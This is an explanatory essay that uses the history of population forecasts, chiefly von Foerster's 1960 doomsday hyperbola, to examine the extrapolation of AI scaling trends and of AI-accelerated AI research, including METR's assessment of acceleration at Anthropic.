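# What failed population extrapolations teach about extrapolating AI scaling trends

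## Growth curves and the quantities being forecast

Population forecasting estimates how many people will live in a country, or in the world, at a future date. The modern debate about it began in 1798, when the English economist Thomas Malthus published an essay on food supply as a limit to population. Since then, many forecasters have fitted a curve to past population counts and extended it. Several of the best-known forecasts missed by wide margins, though others, mostly less famous, came close.

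People who forecast artificial intelligence often plot a quantity against time, such as the computation used to train new models, then fit a curve and read off future values. Two centuries of population forecasting may offer them lessons, and the comparison has at least a mathematical basis. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI systems that help to build their successors, and starts from the standard equation for a growing animal population.

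### Three growth laws

Let N be the size of a population and t the time in years. Then dN/dt is the speed of growth at a given moment, in people per year. Dividing that speed by N gives the growth rate. For example, a village of 1,000 that gains 20 people in a year has a growth rate of 2 percent per year. Most of the forecasts discussed here follow one of three laws, which differ in what happens to the growth rate as N increases.

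Under exponential growth the growth rate, r, stays constant:

dN/dt = rN

The solution is N(t) = N₀ exp(rt), where N₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is also constant, at about 0.69/r. At 2 percent a year, a population doubles every 35 years, whether it starts from a thousand people or a billion. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) traces this law to Malthus and the next one to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst.

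Under logistic growth the growth rate falls as the population gets larger:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call carrying capacity. While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at the inflection point, where N is half of K. The usual justification is that growth slows as more individuals compete for the same food. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) cites fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes as populations that follow the curve reasonably well.

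Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with size:

dN/dt = aN^(1+e), with e greater than 0

Here a and e are constants (e is not the base of natural logarithms). A law of this kind makes sense if a larger population improves its own conditions, for example because more people produce more inventions. If g is the initial growth rate, the solution is N(t) = N₀ / (1 − egt)^(1/e). The expression in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/(eg), so the formula gives an infinite population at that date, whereas an exponential curve stays finite at every date.

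The curves below compare the laws for a quantity that starts at 100 and at first grows by 2 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve has e = 1.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 30 | 182 | 178 | 250 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
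| 49 | 266 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 272 | 252 | infinite |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | – |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | – |

For ten years the three columns stay within 3 percent of one another. The hyperbola diverges first. It takes 25 years to double from 100 to 200, then 12.5 years to reach 400 and a little over six to reach 800. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the hyperbola grows without limit as it approaches year 50. The other two curves are still only 8 percent apart at year 50, but by year 200 the exponential is six times as high as the other.

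Scatter in real measurements makes the laws harder to tell apart. The estimates of past world population that von Foerster and colleagues collected deviated from their fitted curve by roughly 7 percent. Scatter of that size would hide the gap between the exponential and hyperbolic columns for about the first fifteen years. A longer record helps, but its length should be measured in doublings rather than years. If the starting growth rate were 200 percent a year instead of 2, everything in the table would happen a hundred times sooner, and the hyperbola would reach infinity in six months. A decade of data on a fast-growing AI quantity can therefore contain as many doublings as centuries of population data.

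Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For hyperbolic growth, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) recommends plotting 1/N, because when e = 1 it falls in a straight line towards zero and any departure from the law shows up as a bend.

Graphing the data doesn't reveal a distant ceiling, though. If the ceiling in the example is raised from 1,000 to 10,000 and the starting growth rate stays at 2 percent, the value at year 10 moves only from 121.9 to 122.1. A measurement error of a fifth of a percent could therefore hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling. The AI evaluation group METR declines to fit logistic curves to its data partly for this reason. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side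 of the curve is available.

A population can also move from one growth law to another. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, Zaccone (2025) obtains all three laws as limiting cases of a single equation. Yakovenko divides the record since 10,000 BCE into four stages, each with its own formula. A good fit to one stage is weak evidence about the next unless the forecaster knows what caused the growth and whether that cause will last.

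### What moves a population

A country's population changes through births, deaths and migration. Migration cancels out for the world as a whole, so the world's growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. None of the three equations represents births and deaths separately. A population with many births and many deaths can have the same growth rate as one with few of both.

Demographers summarise births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current age-specific birth rates. Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. It is about 2.1 where mortality is low. It exceeds 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents. It is higher where more children die, and the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion*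 (2000) put it at 2.4 for the developing world of the time.

The demographic transition is the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, and the population grows quickly until births follow. Growth continues for decades after births fall, because a population that has been growing contains many young people who have not yet had children. Demographers call this population momentum. In 2000 half the world's people were under 27, and the National Research Council expected momentum to account for more than half of world growth to 2050.

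"Growth is slowing" can mean that the growth rate is falling or that the amount added each year is shrinking. The world population's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s at just over 2 percent a year, but the number of people added each year kept rising until the late 1980s, when it reached 86 million. Annual additions rose for about twenty years after the rate peaked because the falling rate applied to a growing population.

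### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, such as fertility falling to replacement level by a certain year, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen. On a strict reading, a projection can be wrong only if it contains an arithmetic mistake, whatever the population later does.

Some specialists find the distinction between projections and forecasts too convenient. *Introduction: The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* argues that it is false because users need forecasts and treat whatever demographers give them as forecasts. The National Research Council keeps the two definitions but follows common usage, in which the middle of several projections counts as the forecast.

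The 1960 *Doomsday* article shows how easily a projection turns into a forecast. Its subtitle projects that human population will approach infinity in November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". A few pages later, the article makes a forecast by claiming to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

AI trend lines have the same ambiguity. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) say what their trend would imply if it continued and if their results carried over to real software work. They also discuss what might speed the trend up or slow it down. Readers who repeat only the resulting date turn a projection into a forecast. Keeping the stated assumptions also lets later readers find out which one failed if the projection misses.

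### The quantities people extrapolate in AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). It does not directly measure how capable the model is, because better methods can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers call this improvement in methods algorithmic progress.

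The stock of training data is the amount of usable material that exists for models to learn from. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The size of a dataset is the amount a particular model trained on. Datasets can grow much faster than the stock while most of the stock remains unused.

Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the writer could often have chosen a different next word. Loss therefore falls towards a floor above zero, whereas the other quantities rise.

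No model can score above 100 percent on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, so once the best models get near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI built its capability index (ECI) to get around this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones.

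The units of that scale are a convention. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These two points define the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water define degrees Celsius, and its zero has no special meaning. So it doesn't make sense to call the second model 15 percent more capable than the first, or to calculate a doubling time for the index. Differences between scores are still comparable, and Epoch AI also converts index values back into a model's expected score on each benchmark.

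METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person a few seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longer tasks take a working day or more. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50 percent. This curve describes one model's results at one moment, so its shape has no bearing on whether progress over time will level off. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, because models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

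Compute, data and time horizon all have a true zero, so growth rates and doubling times are meaningful for them. But they measure very different things, and a change in the growth rate of one need not appear in the others.

### Which forecasts failed, and in which direction

The best-known failure in this history is a 1960 formula that had the population approaching infinity in 2026. The formula was hyperbolic, and it could produce a date only for that reason, because exponential growth stays finite at every date. It is often wrongly described, as when the Argentine newspaper El Cronista called the growth exponential. The formula's authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and were not demographers.

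Demographers' projections of the world total were much more accurate. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares United Nations projections published since 1968 with later estimates for the years up to 2020, and finds none that was off by more than 5 percent. The experts were therefore close, and the curve was not an exponential, so it is inaccurate to draw the lesson that "experts extended an exponential and were wrong."

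The main failures, in order of date, are these:

- Malthus argued in 1798 that food production would hold population down, and he was far too low: the world went from about 1 billion people to 6 billion over the next two centuries.
- The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States in 1920, and the country later grew past their ceiling.
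- In the 1930s and 1940s many demographers took the low birth rates of the Depression as permanent and expected Western populations to level off or shrink, so the postwar baby boom left their totals too low.
- Von Foerster and colleagues were too high in 1960, because the growth rate stopped rising with population size and began to fall.
- The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, which put deaths far too high and the food supply too low.

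Only the 1960 forecast expected too many people. The other four expected limits or decline that did not arrive on time.

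## The 1960 forecast of infinite population and why it failed

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published their doomsday article in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, calls it something of a sensation, discussed in newspapers and magazines around the world. Its formula, which had three constants, gave roughly the right population for about thirty years, but its figure for 2020 was more than three times the actual population.

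### The coalition argument

Von Foerster and colleagues began with a population whose birth and death rates per member are constant. They called the difference between the two rates, which is the growth rate, "productivity". Biologists usually assume that productivity falls as an animal population grows, and the simplest version of that assumption gives the logistic curve.

The authors suspected that people were different from other animals, for reasons they took from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Animals that communicate poorly play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. People can talk to one another and form coalitions. If the coalitions keep merging, the whole population in effect becomes a single player against nature, and extra members can make that player stronger. The authors saw signs of this in the growth of cities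 over the preceding centuries and of mass communication over the preceding decades.

None of these signs concerned births or deaths. The authors relied on a single remark to connect stronger coalitions to faster growth: productivity "reflects in a sense the living standard of the population". A larger coalition lives better, and they took better living to mean a higher growth rate, without offering separate evidence for that step.

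In symbols, they let productivity rise as a power of the population, a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. The equation for growth then becomes

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

which is the hyperbolic law with 1/k in the place of e. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k, and t₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. The growth rate at any moment works out as k divided by the number of years left before t₀.

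### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

To find the constants, the authors searched the literature and collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Many came from general reference works such as encyclopedias and almanacs. The authors threw out figures that seemed to copy one another, and they left 1958 out of the calculation. They preferred world totals to regional ones because migration and local fluctuations matter less in a total. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

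N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population multiplied by the years left is always about 180 billion. With 67 years left in 1960, this rule gives 2.7 billion people.

The .87 in the forecast date of 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke about this birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The standard fitting procedure gave an error of 5.5 years either way, which put doomsday between 2021 and 2032.

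Even that error is too small, because it measures only the scatter of the estimates around the curve and assumes that the curve is right. The paper defended the extrapolation by noting that it reached only 4 percent beyond the last observation, counting in calendar years from the birth of Christ. The extrapolation looks much longer when measured in doublings of the population. Under the paper's formula, the population rose from 95 million in the year 0 to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings. It would then double another six times by November 2025, and infinitely many times in the final year.

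They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts 200,000 people on Earth a million years ago and the first human being 200 billion years ago, although the highest age of the universe they could cite was 24 billion years. They accepted that the law must fail in the remote past because its assumption about communication loses its meaning there.

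### How fast the doublings shrink

Suppose that τ years remain before t₀. The population will have doubled after a further d years if (τ − d)^k is half of τ^k. Solving for d gives

d = τ(1 − 2^(−1/k))

The expression in brackets equals one half if k is 1 and 0.503 if k is 0.99, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. From 1960, the next doubling should therefore take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. The growth rate on the curve in 1960 was 1.5 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, a doubling would take 47 years, but it takes less time on the hyperbola because the rate keeps rising.

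The article prints 0.445 instead of 0.503, but 0.445 does not follow from its general formula. Some later accounts agree better with the printed number than with the correct one. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population in 1960 was doubling about every 30 years, which is the doubling time that 0.445 gives.

### Joke, warning or forecast

Ansley Coale, a leading American demographer, wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers took the article for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. The authors replied that birth and death rates might be enough to describe fruit flies but not people, and they advised Coale to find a physicist who could explain the equations. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* recounts the exchange. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches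 of letters from 1961 and a 1962 article in which the authors discussed the difference between projections and forecasts.

People still disagree about which of the two they had made. In the autumn of 2026, as the forecast date approached, *Science* published a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, on the model's novelty, early successes and eventual failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that Birchenall overlooked the irony. Rocha had discussed the 1960 article with von Foerster, and remembers it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. By Rocha's account, von Foerster's larger point was that one cannot use past data to predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

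The text gives this reading some support. The subtitle is conditional, and the article ends by discussing how humanity might keep its population steady, which would be pointless if the authors had thought the date was unavoidable. The historian Alan MacEachern also told Gibbs that the authors probably did not believe humanity would end that day. Rocha's testimony is first-hand, but it comes from an admirer whose career von Foerster helped launch.

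But von Foerster and colleagues did make at least one serious forecast. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. They wrote that people would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The forecast about food has held up fairly well so far.

Even as a warning, the article contained a prediction that growth would keep accelerating unless humanity deliberately controlled its numbers. No worldwide control followed. Several governments ran family-planning programmes, but the world's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, about a decade before China introduced its one-child policy. Treating the article as a warning excuses the date it gave, but the curve was still wrong about how an uncontrolled population would grow.

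Headlines rarely include researchers' disclaimers about their models. When Zaccone and the late Kostya Trachenko revisited the 1960 scenario with their own model, Zaccone stressed that the result was "not a forecast". Gizmodo quoted that statement in an article announcing that the global population could crash by 2064.

### The formula's record

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of world population. Differences come from unrounded figures.

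| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Difference | Growth rate on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 237% too high | 14.4% |

For three decades the supposedly absurd formula underestimated the world's population. When the mathematician James Serrin wrote to *Science* in 1975 asking "Is Doomsday on Target?", the population was already well above the formula's prediction. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, when there were about 5 billion people and the formula predicted 4.7 billion. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, about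 halfway to doomsday.

These checks compared population totals, which are slow to show a change in the growth rate, but the coalition argument was about the rate itself. Under the formula, each additional billion people should raise the growth rate by about half a percentage point. Between the late 1960s and 1987 the world gained roughly 1.5 billion people, so the rate should have risen by about 0.8 points. Instead it fell from just over 2 percent to about 1.7 percent. The theory had therefore stopped working some twenty years before its failure was visible in the totals.

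The delay arose because falling death rates had pushed growth above the fitted curve, leaving the population at least 12 percent ahead of the forecast by 1975. From then on, the population grew at a lower rate than the formula predicted, but it took about two decades for the lead to disappear. Someone who checked the total in 1987 would have called the forecast a success, even though the population grew by 86 million people that year, not the 116 million the formula gave.

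The dates of successive doublings show the same pattern. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that the world reached 1 billion people in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. Those doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years, whereas the formula predicted 95, 47 and 23. The population reached 4 billion six years earlier than the formula predicted, but reached 8 billion eighteen years later than predicted.

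Biology would soon have stopped the hyperbola in any case. Hart gives a birth rate of 32 per thousand people in 1960. If nobody had died, that rate would have produced growth of 3.2 percent a year, which the formula passes in 1996. After that, the birth rate would have had to rise for the population to keep up with the formula, even with no deaths. Yakovenko makes a related argument that the characteristic time of growth on a hyperbola shrinks towards zero, and that human population growth cannot keep accelerating once that time is comparable to a human life.

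### A refit with modern data

To test whether the date came from the poor data of 1960, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates that run from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well, with a singularity, the date at which the formula becomes infinite, in 2030. Better data and forty more years of observations therefore moved the predicted date by about three years.

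The claim that the formula fits two millennia held up much worse. Yakovenko finds that population before 1700 followed a far slower curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130, and that the speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1693. A forecaster at that time, using today's reconstructed figures, would have missed the date forecast in 1960 by about 1,100 years. The 1960 paper had claimed that Elizabeth I, a century earlier, could have come within 110 years. The slower curve also gives about 190 million people at the start of the Christian era, twice as many as the 1960 formula. That formula appeared to fit two thousand years of history because of a handful of rough early estimates in encyclopedias.

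Since no population can be infinite, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak:

N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + w²)

Here C is a constant and w sets the width of the peak. The formula behaves like the old hyperbola far from t₀, but close to t₀ the w² term stops the denominator from reaching zero. With w at 32 years, the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062.

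This forecast already looks doubtful. The world still adds about 70 million people a year, and Yakovenko's curve allows for fewer than half as many in 2026. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the current United Nations figure as about 8.3 billion, which is above the predicted maximum. This is weaker evidence, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank totals, which have run slightly lower in recent years. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion late in the century. Yakovenko's equation is symmetrical around t₀, so it was bound to place the peak at the singularity of the old hyperbola, whatever was happening to births and deaths.

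### More people, more ideas, more food

The coalition argument was vague about how population size affects growth. Three decades later, the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism with a two-part model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers one million BCE to 1990.

The first comes from Malthus. Output depends on technology (A), population (N) and a fixed amount of land. Because land is fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output. With land set to 1, output is A·N^α, where α is between 0 and 1, and income per head is A·N^(α−1). When technology improves, income per head rises above subsistence. More children are then born and survive, and the population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. If α is one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by 2 percent and leaves income per head unchanged.

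The other part concerns ideas. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to N. Since population follows technology, its growth rate is also proportional to N. This gives the hyperbolic law with e = 1, almost exactly the exponent found in the 1960 fit.

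Yakovenko derives a similar law from a pair of equations. Let F stand for what a civilisation has accumulated, such as knowledge and infrastructure, and let b and c be constants:

dN/dt = bFN
dF/dt = cFN

In the first equation, the population's growth rate is proportional to F. In the second, F grows faster when there is more of it and when there are more people to build on it. Dividing one equation by the other shows that F increases linearly with N. The population's growth rate is therefore a constant plus a term proportional to N, which dominates when the population is large.

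Kremer found that over most of history and prehistory, population grew faster when it was larger, roughly in proportion to its size. He also compared parts of the world that developed separately for thousands of years after rising seas cut the land bridges between them at the end of the last ice age, about 10,000 BCE. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the Old World had roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had some of the simplest technology on record, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

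The comparison of regions is more persuasive than the long time series because it does not depend on a single upward curve. But it covers only five regions, which differed in much besides size, including the plants and animals available for farming. The long time series, like all such series, is weak because scholars reconstructed the early totals from very little evidence. A steady feedback loop also does not explain the sudden jump that Yakovenko finds around 1700. Yakovenko credits fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by about 18 parts per million for every additional billion people between 1700 and 2000. But the same linear relationship would appear if people simply burned fuel in proportion to their numbers, so it does not establish how much the fuel contributed to population growth.

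### The broken link

People kept having new ideas after the 1960s, and output kept growing. By World Bank figures, output per head roughly tripled between 1960 and the early 2020s, while the population more than doubled. In Kremer's Malthusian model, output per head could not have risen like this, because extra people would have absorbed the gain. Instead, the extra output raised income per head. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1960, and the birth rate has halved to 16 per thousand, according to Hart.

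In terms of Yakovenko's two equations, F kept rising but the population's growth rate no longer rose with it. Kremer had allowed for this in an extended version of the model, in which population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough, so a long acceleration ends in a slowdown. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not considered that people might choose to have fewer children. That is slightly harsh, since von Foerster and his colleagues did discuss smaller families as a deliberate policy, but their equation left out that possibility. It used a single quantity, productivity, for both the standard of living and the growth rate, and after the 1960s the standard of living rose while the growth rate fell.

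The fit to the historical record could not have revealed the problem. For nearly all of the period it covered, most people lived close to subsistence, and extra food led to population growth. Data from such a period can show that the feedback loop was operating, but they contain almost no information about what parents do when they become rich. The formula's good population totals for the thirty years after 1960 did not test this behavior either, because for most of that time they depended on growth that had already happened.

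Some evidence against the forecast existed in 1960 in the differences between countries, but the authors had deliberately averaged these out by using world totals. Women in Western Europe were having fewer than three children on average, and women in Africa and Latin America about six, even though Western Europe was much richer.

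## The same feedback loop in AI research

World population growth stopped accelerating when rising output no longer led to more births. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI could restore this feedback loop. On his account, wealth had once supported more people, and so more inventors, but after about 1960 much of it went into machines instead. A tractor can replace farm workers but cannot invent a better tractor, so economic growth stopped accelerating too. If AI systems can do research, wealth can again produce more researchers, and Alexander concluded that hyperbolic growth could then resume.

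Alexander called the argument very speculative and credited most of the good ideas in it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It assumes that AI can do the research itself, that more money keeps buying more computing power for that research, and that the discoveries pay for a larger effort next time, but it doesn't require machines much cleverer than people. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually.

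The population loop failed at the link that depended on how many children millions of parents wanted. In AI, the corresponding link depends on a few companies, which can run more copies of a model as soon as they have the computers. They usually profit from doing so, although they could choose to hold back.

### The standard model

Several recent models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

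dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the computational efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating or obstructing one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68 percent more progress. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a fixed research staff can achieve by 16 percent.

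Now suppose that AI does all the research. Its labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, a 1 percent rise in A supplies 1 percent more labour, which speeds up research by about λ percent. It also makes the next proportional gain about β percent harder. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate keeps rising and the formula makes A infinite after 1/((λ − β)g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

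The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes when λ is 0.75 and the starting growth rate is 100 percent a year, compounded continuously. These values are illustrative.

| Doubling | β = 0.25 (exponent 1.5) | β = 0.75 (exponent 1) | β = 1.25 (exponent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 2nd | 5.0 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
| 3rd | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.9 |
| 4th | 2.5 | 8.3 | 28.1 |

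With β at 0.25, efficiency becomes infinite after two years, whereas with β at 1.25 it has only quadrupled by then and never becomes infinite. Near the threshold, a small error in either exponent can change whether efficiency ever becomes infinite. For example, it does so after 20 years if β is 0.7, but never if β is 0.8. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are too rough to settle such close cases.

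Even below the threshold, AI research keeps advancing for as long as compute keeps growing. If C grows at a constant rate c, the growth rate of A settles at λc/(β − λ), which is 1.5c in the slow case.

The 1960 population fit implies an exponent of 2.01. In the AI equation, the exponent is always below 2 because λ cannot exceed 1 and β is positive. The two exponents can be compared, since AI labour is proportional to A when C is fixed, so both describe a growing labour force. Kremer's population model has an exponent of 2 because it assumes that inventors never duplicate one another's work and never run short of ideas.

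So the standard model of AI research has a weaker feedback loop than the one that failed for population. But the exponent had little to do with that failure, because it measures only a loop's strength while every link works. If a link broke, the AI loop could stop in the same way, whatever its exponent.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on the model's power-law form. If A grows at a rate f(A), where f is any positive function, the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. A reaches infinity at a finite date only if that integral is finite.

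It is infinite for f(A) = A log A, although growth is faster than any exponential. Starting from 10, A might square each period, reaching 100 after one, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

Such cases are rare in equations where growth is continuous, but they become normal once the model includes the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Demographers use the same term for the average age of parents when their children are born. In AI research, a system has to help design its successor, and the successor has to be trained before it can start on the next one.

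If every trip around the loop takes at least three months, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by that date. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both conditions. If AI researchers double computing speed in two years, and the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, their sum has no limit and there is no asymptote.

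Shrinking doubling times alone may not show that growth is hyperbolic. They shrink towards zero on a hyperbola, but they can also do so when each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed three months, if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last.

Biology sets a minimum for human generation times, and AI generation times probably have minimums too. Ord's examples range from seconds for a system that rewrites the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole process and are likely to run out of improvements early. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes over research, settle into a faster exponential once generation times reach their minimum, and eventually level off.

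Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise expect friction to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, as it typically does in finite natural systems. They say nobody knows when that friction would take hold in AI research.

The absence of an asymptote is not very reassuring, because a loop that took three months and doubled capability each time would still multiply it sixteenfold in a year. A short record also cannot show whether growth is heading toward an asymptote. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would be clear evidence of acceleration, but if they kept rising by ten points a month, there would still be no asymptote. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

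### What the companies' records show

The most detailed public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

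The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty, much as the 5.5-year error on the doomsday date did. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were.

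The result also depends on internal models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models don't fit that pattern. Few outsiders had expected such a large speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

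METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence for that estimate is secret. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk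 Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR measured the rate of progress, so its assessment tests the feedback loop more directly than the population totals that seemed to confirm the doomsday formula until the 1990s. But a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising, and a single comparison between an earlier and a later period fits a one-time increase to a new constant rate just as well.

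Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (Morris, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves*, 2026).

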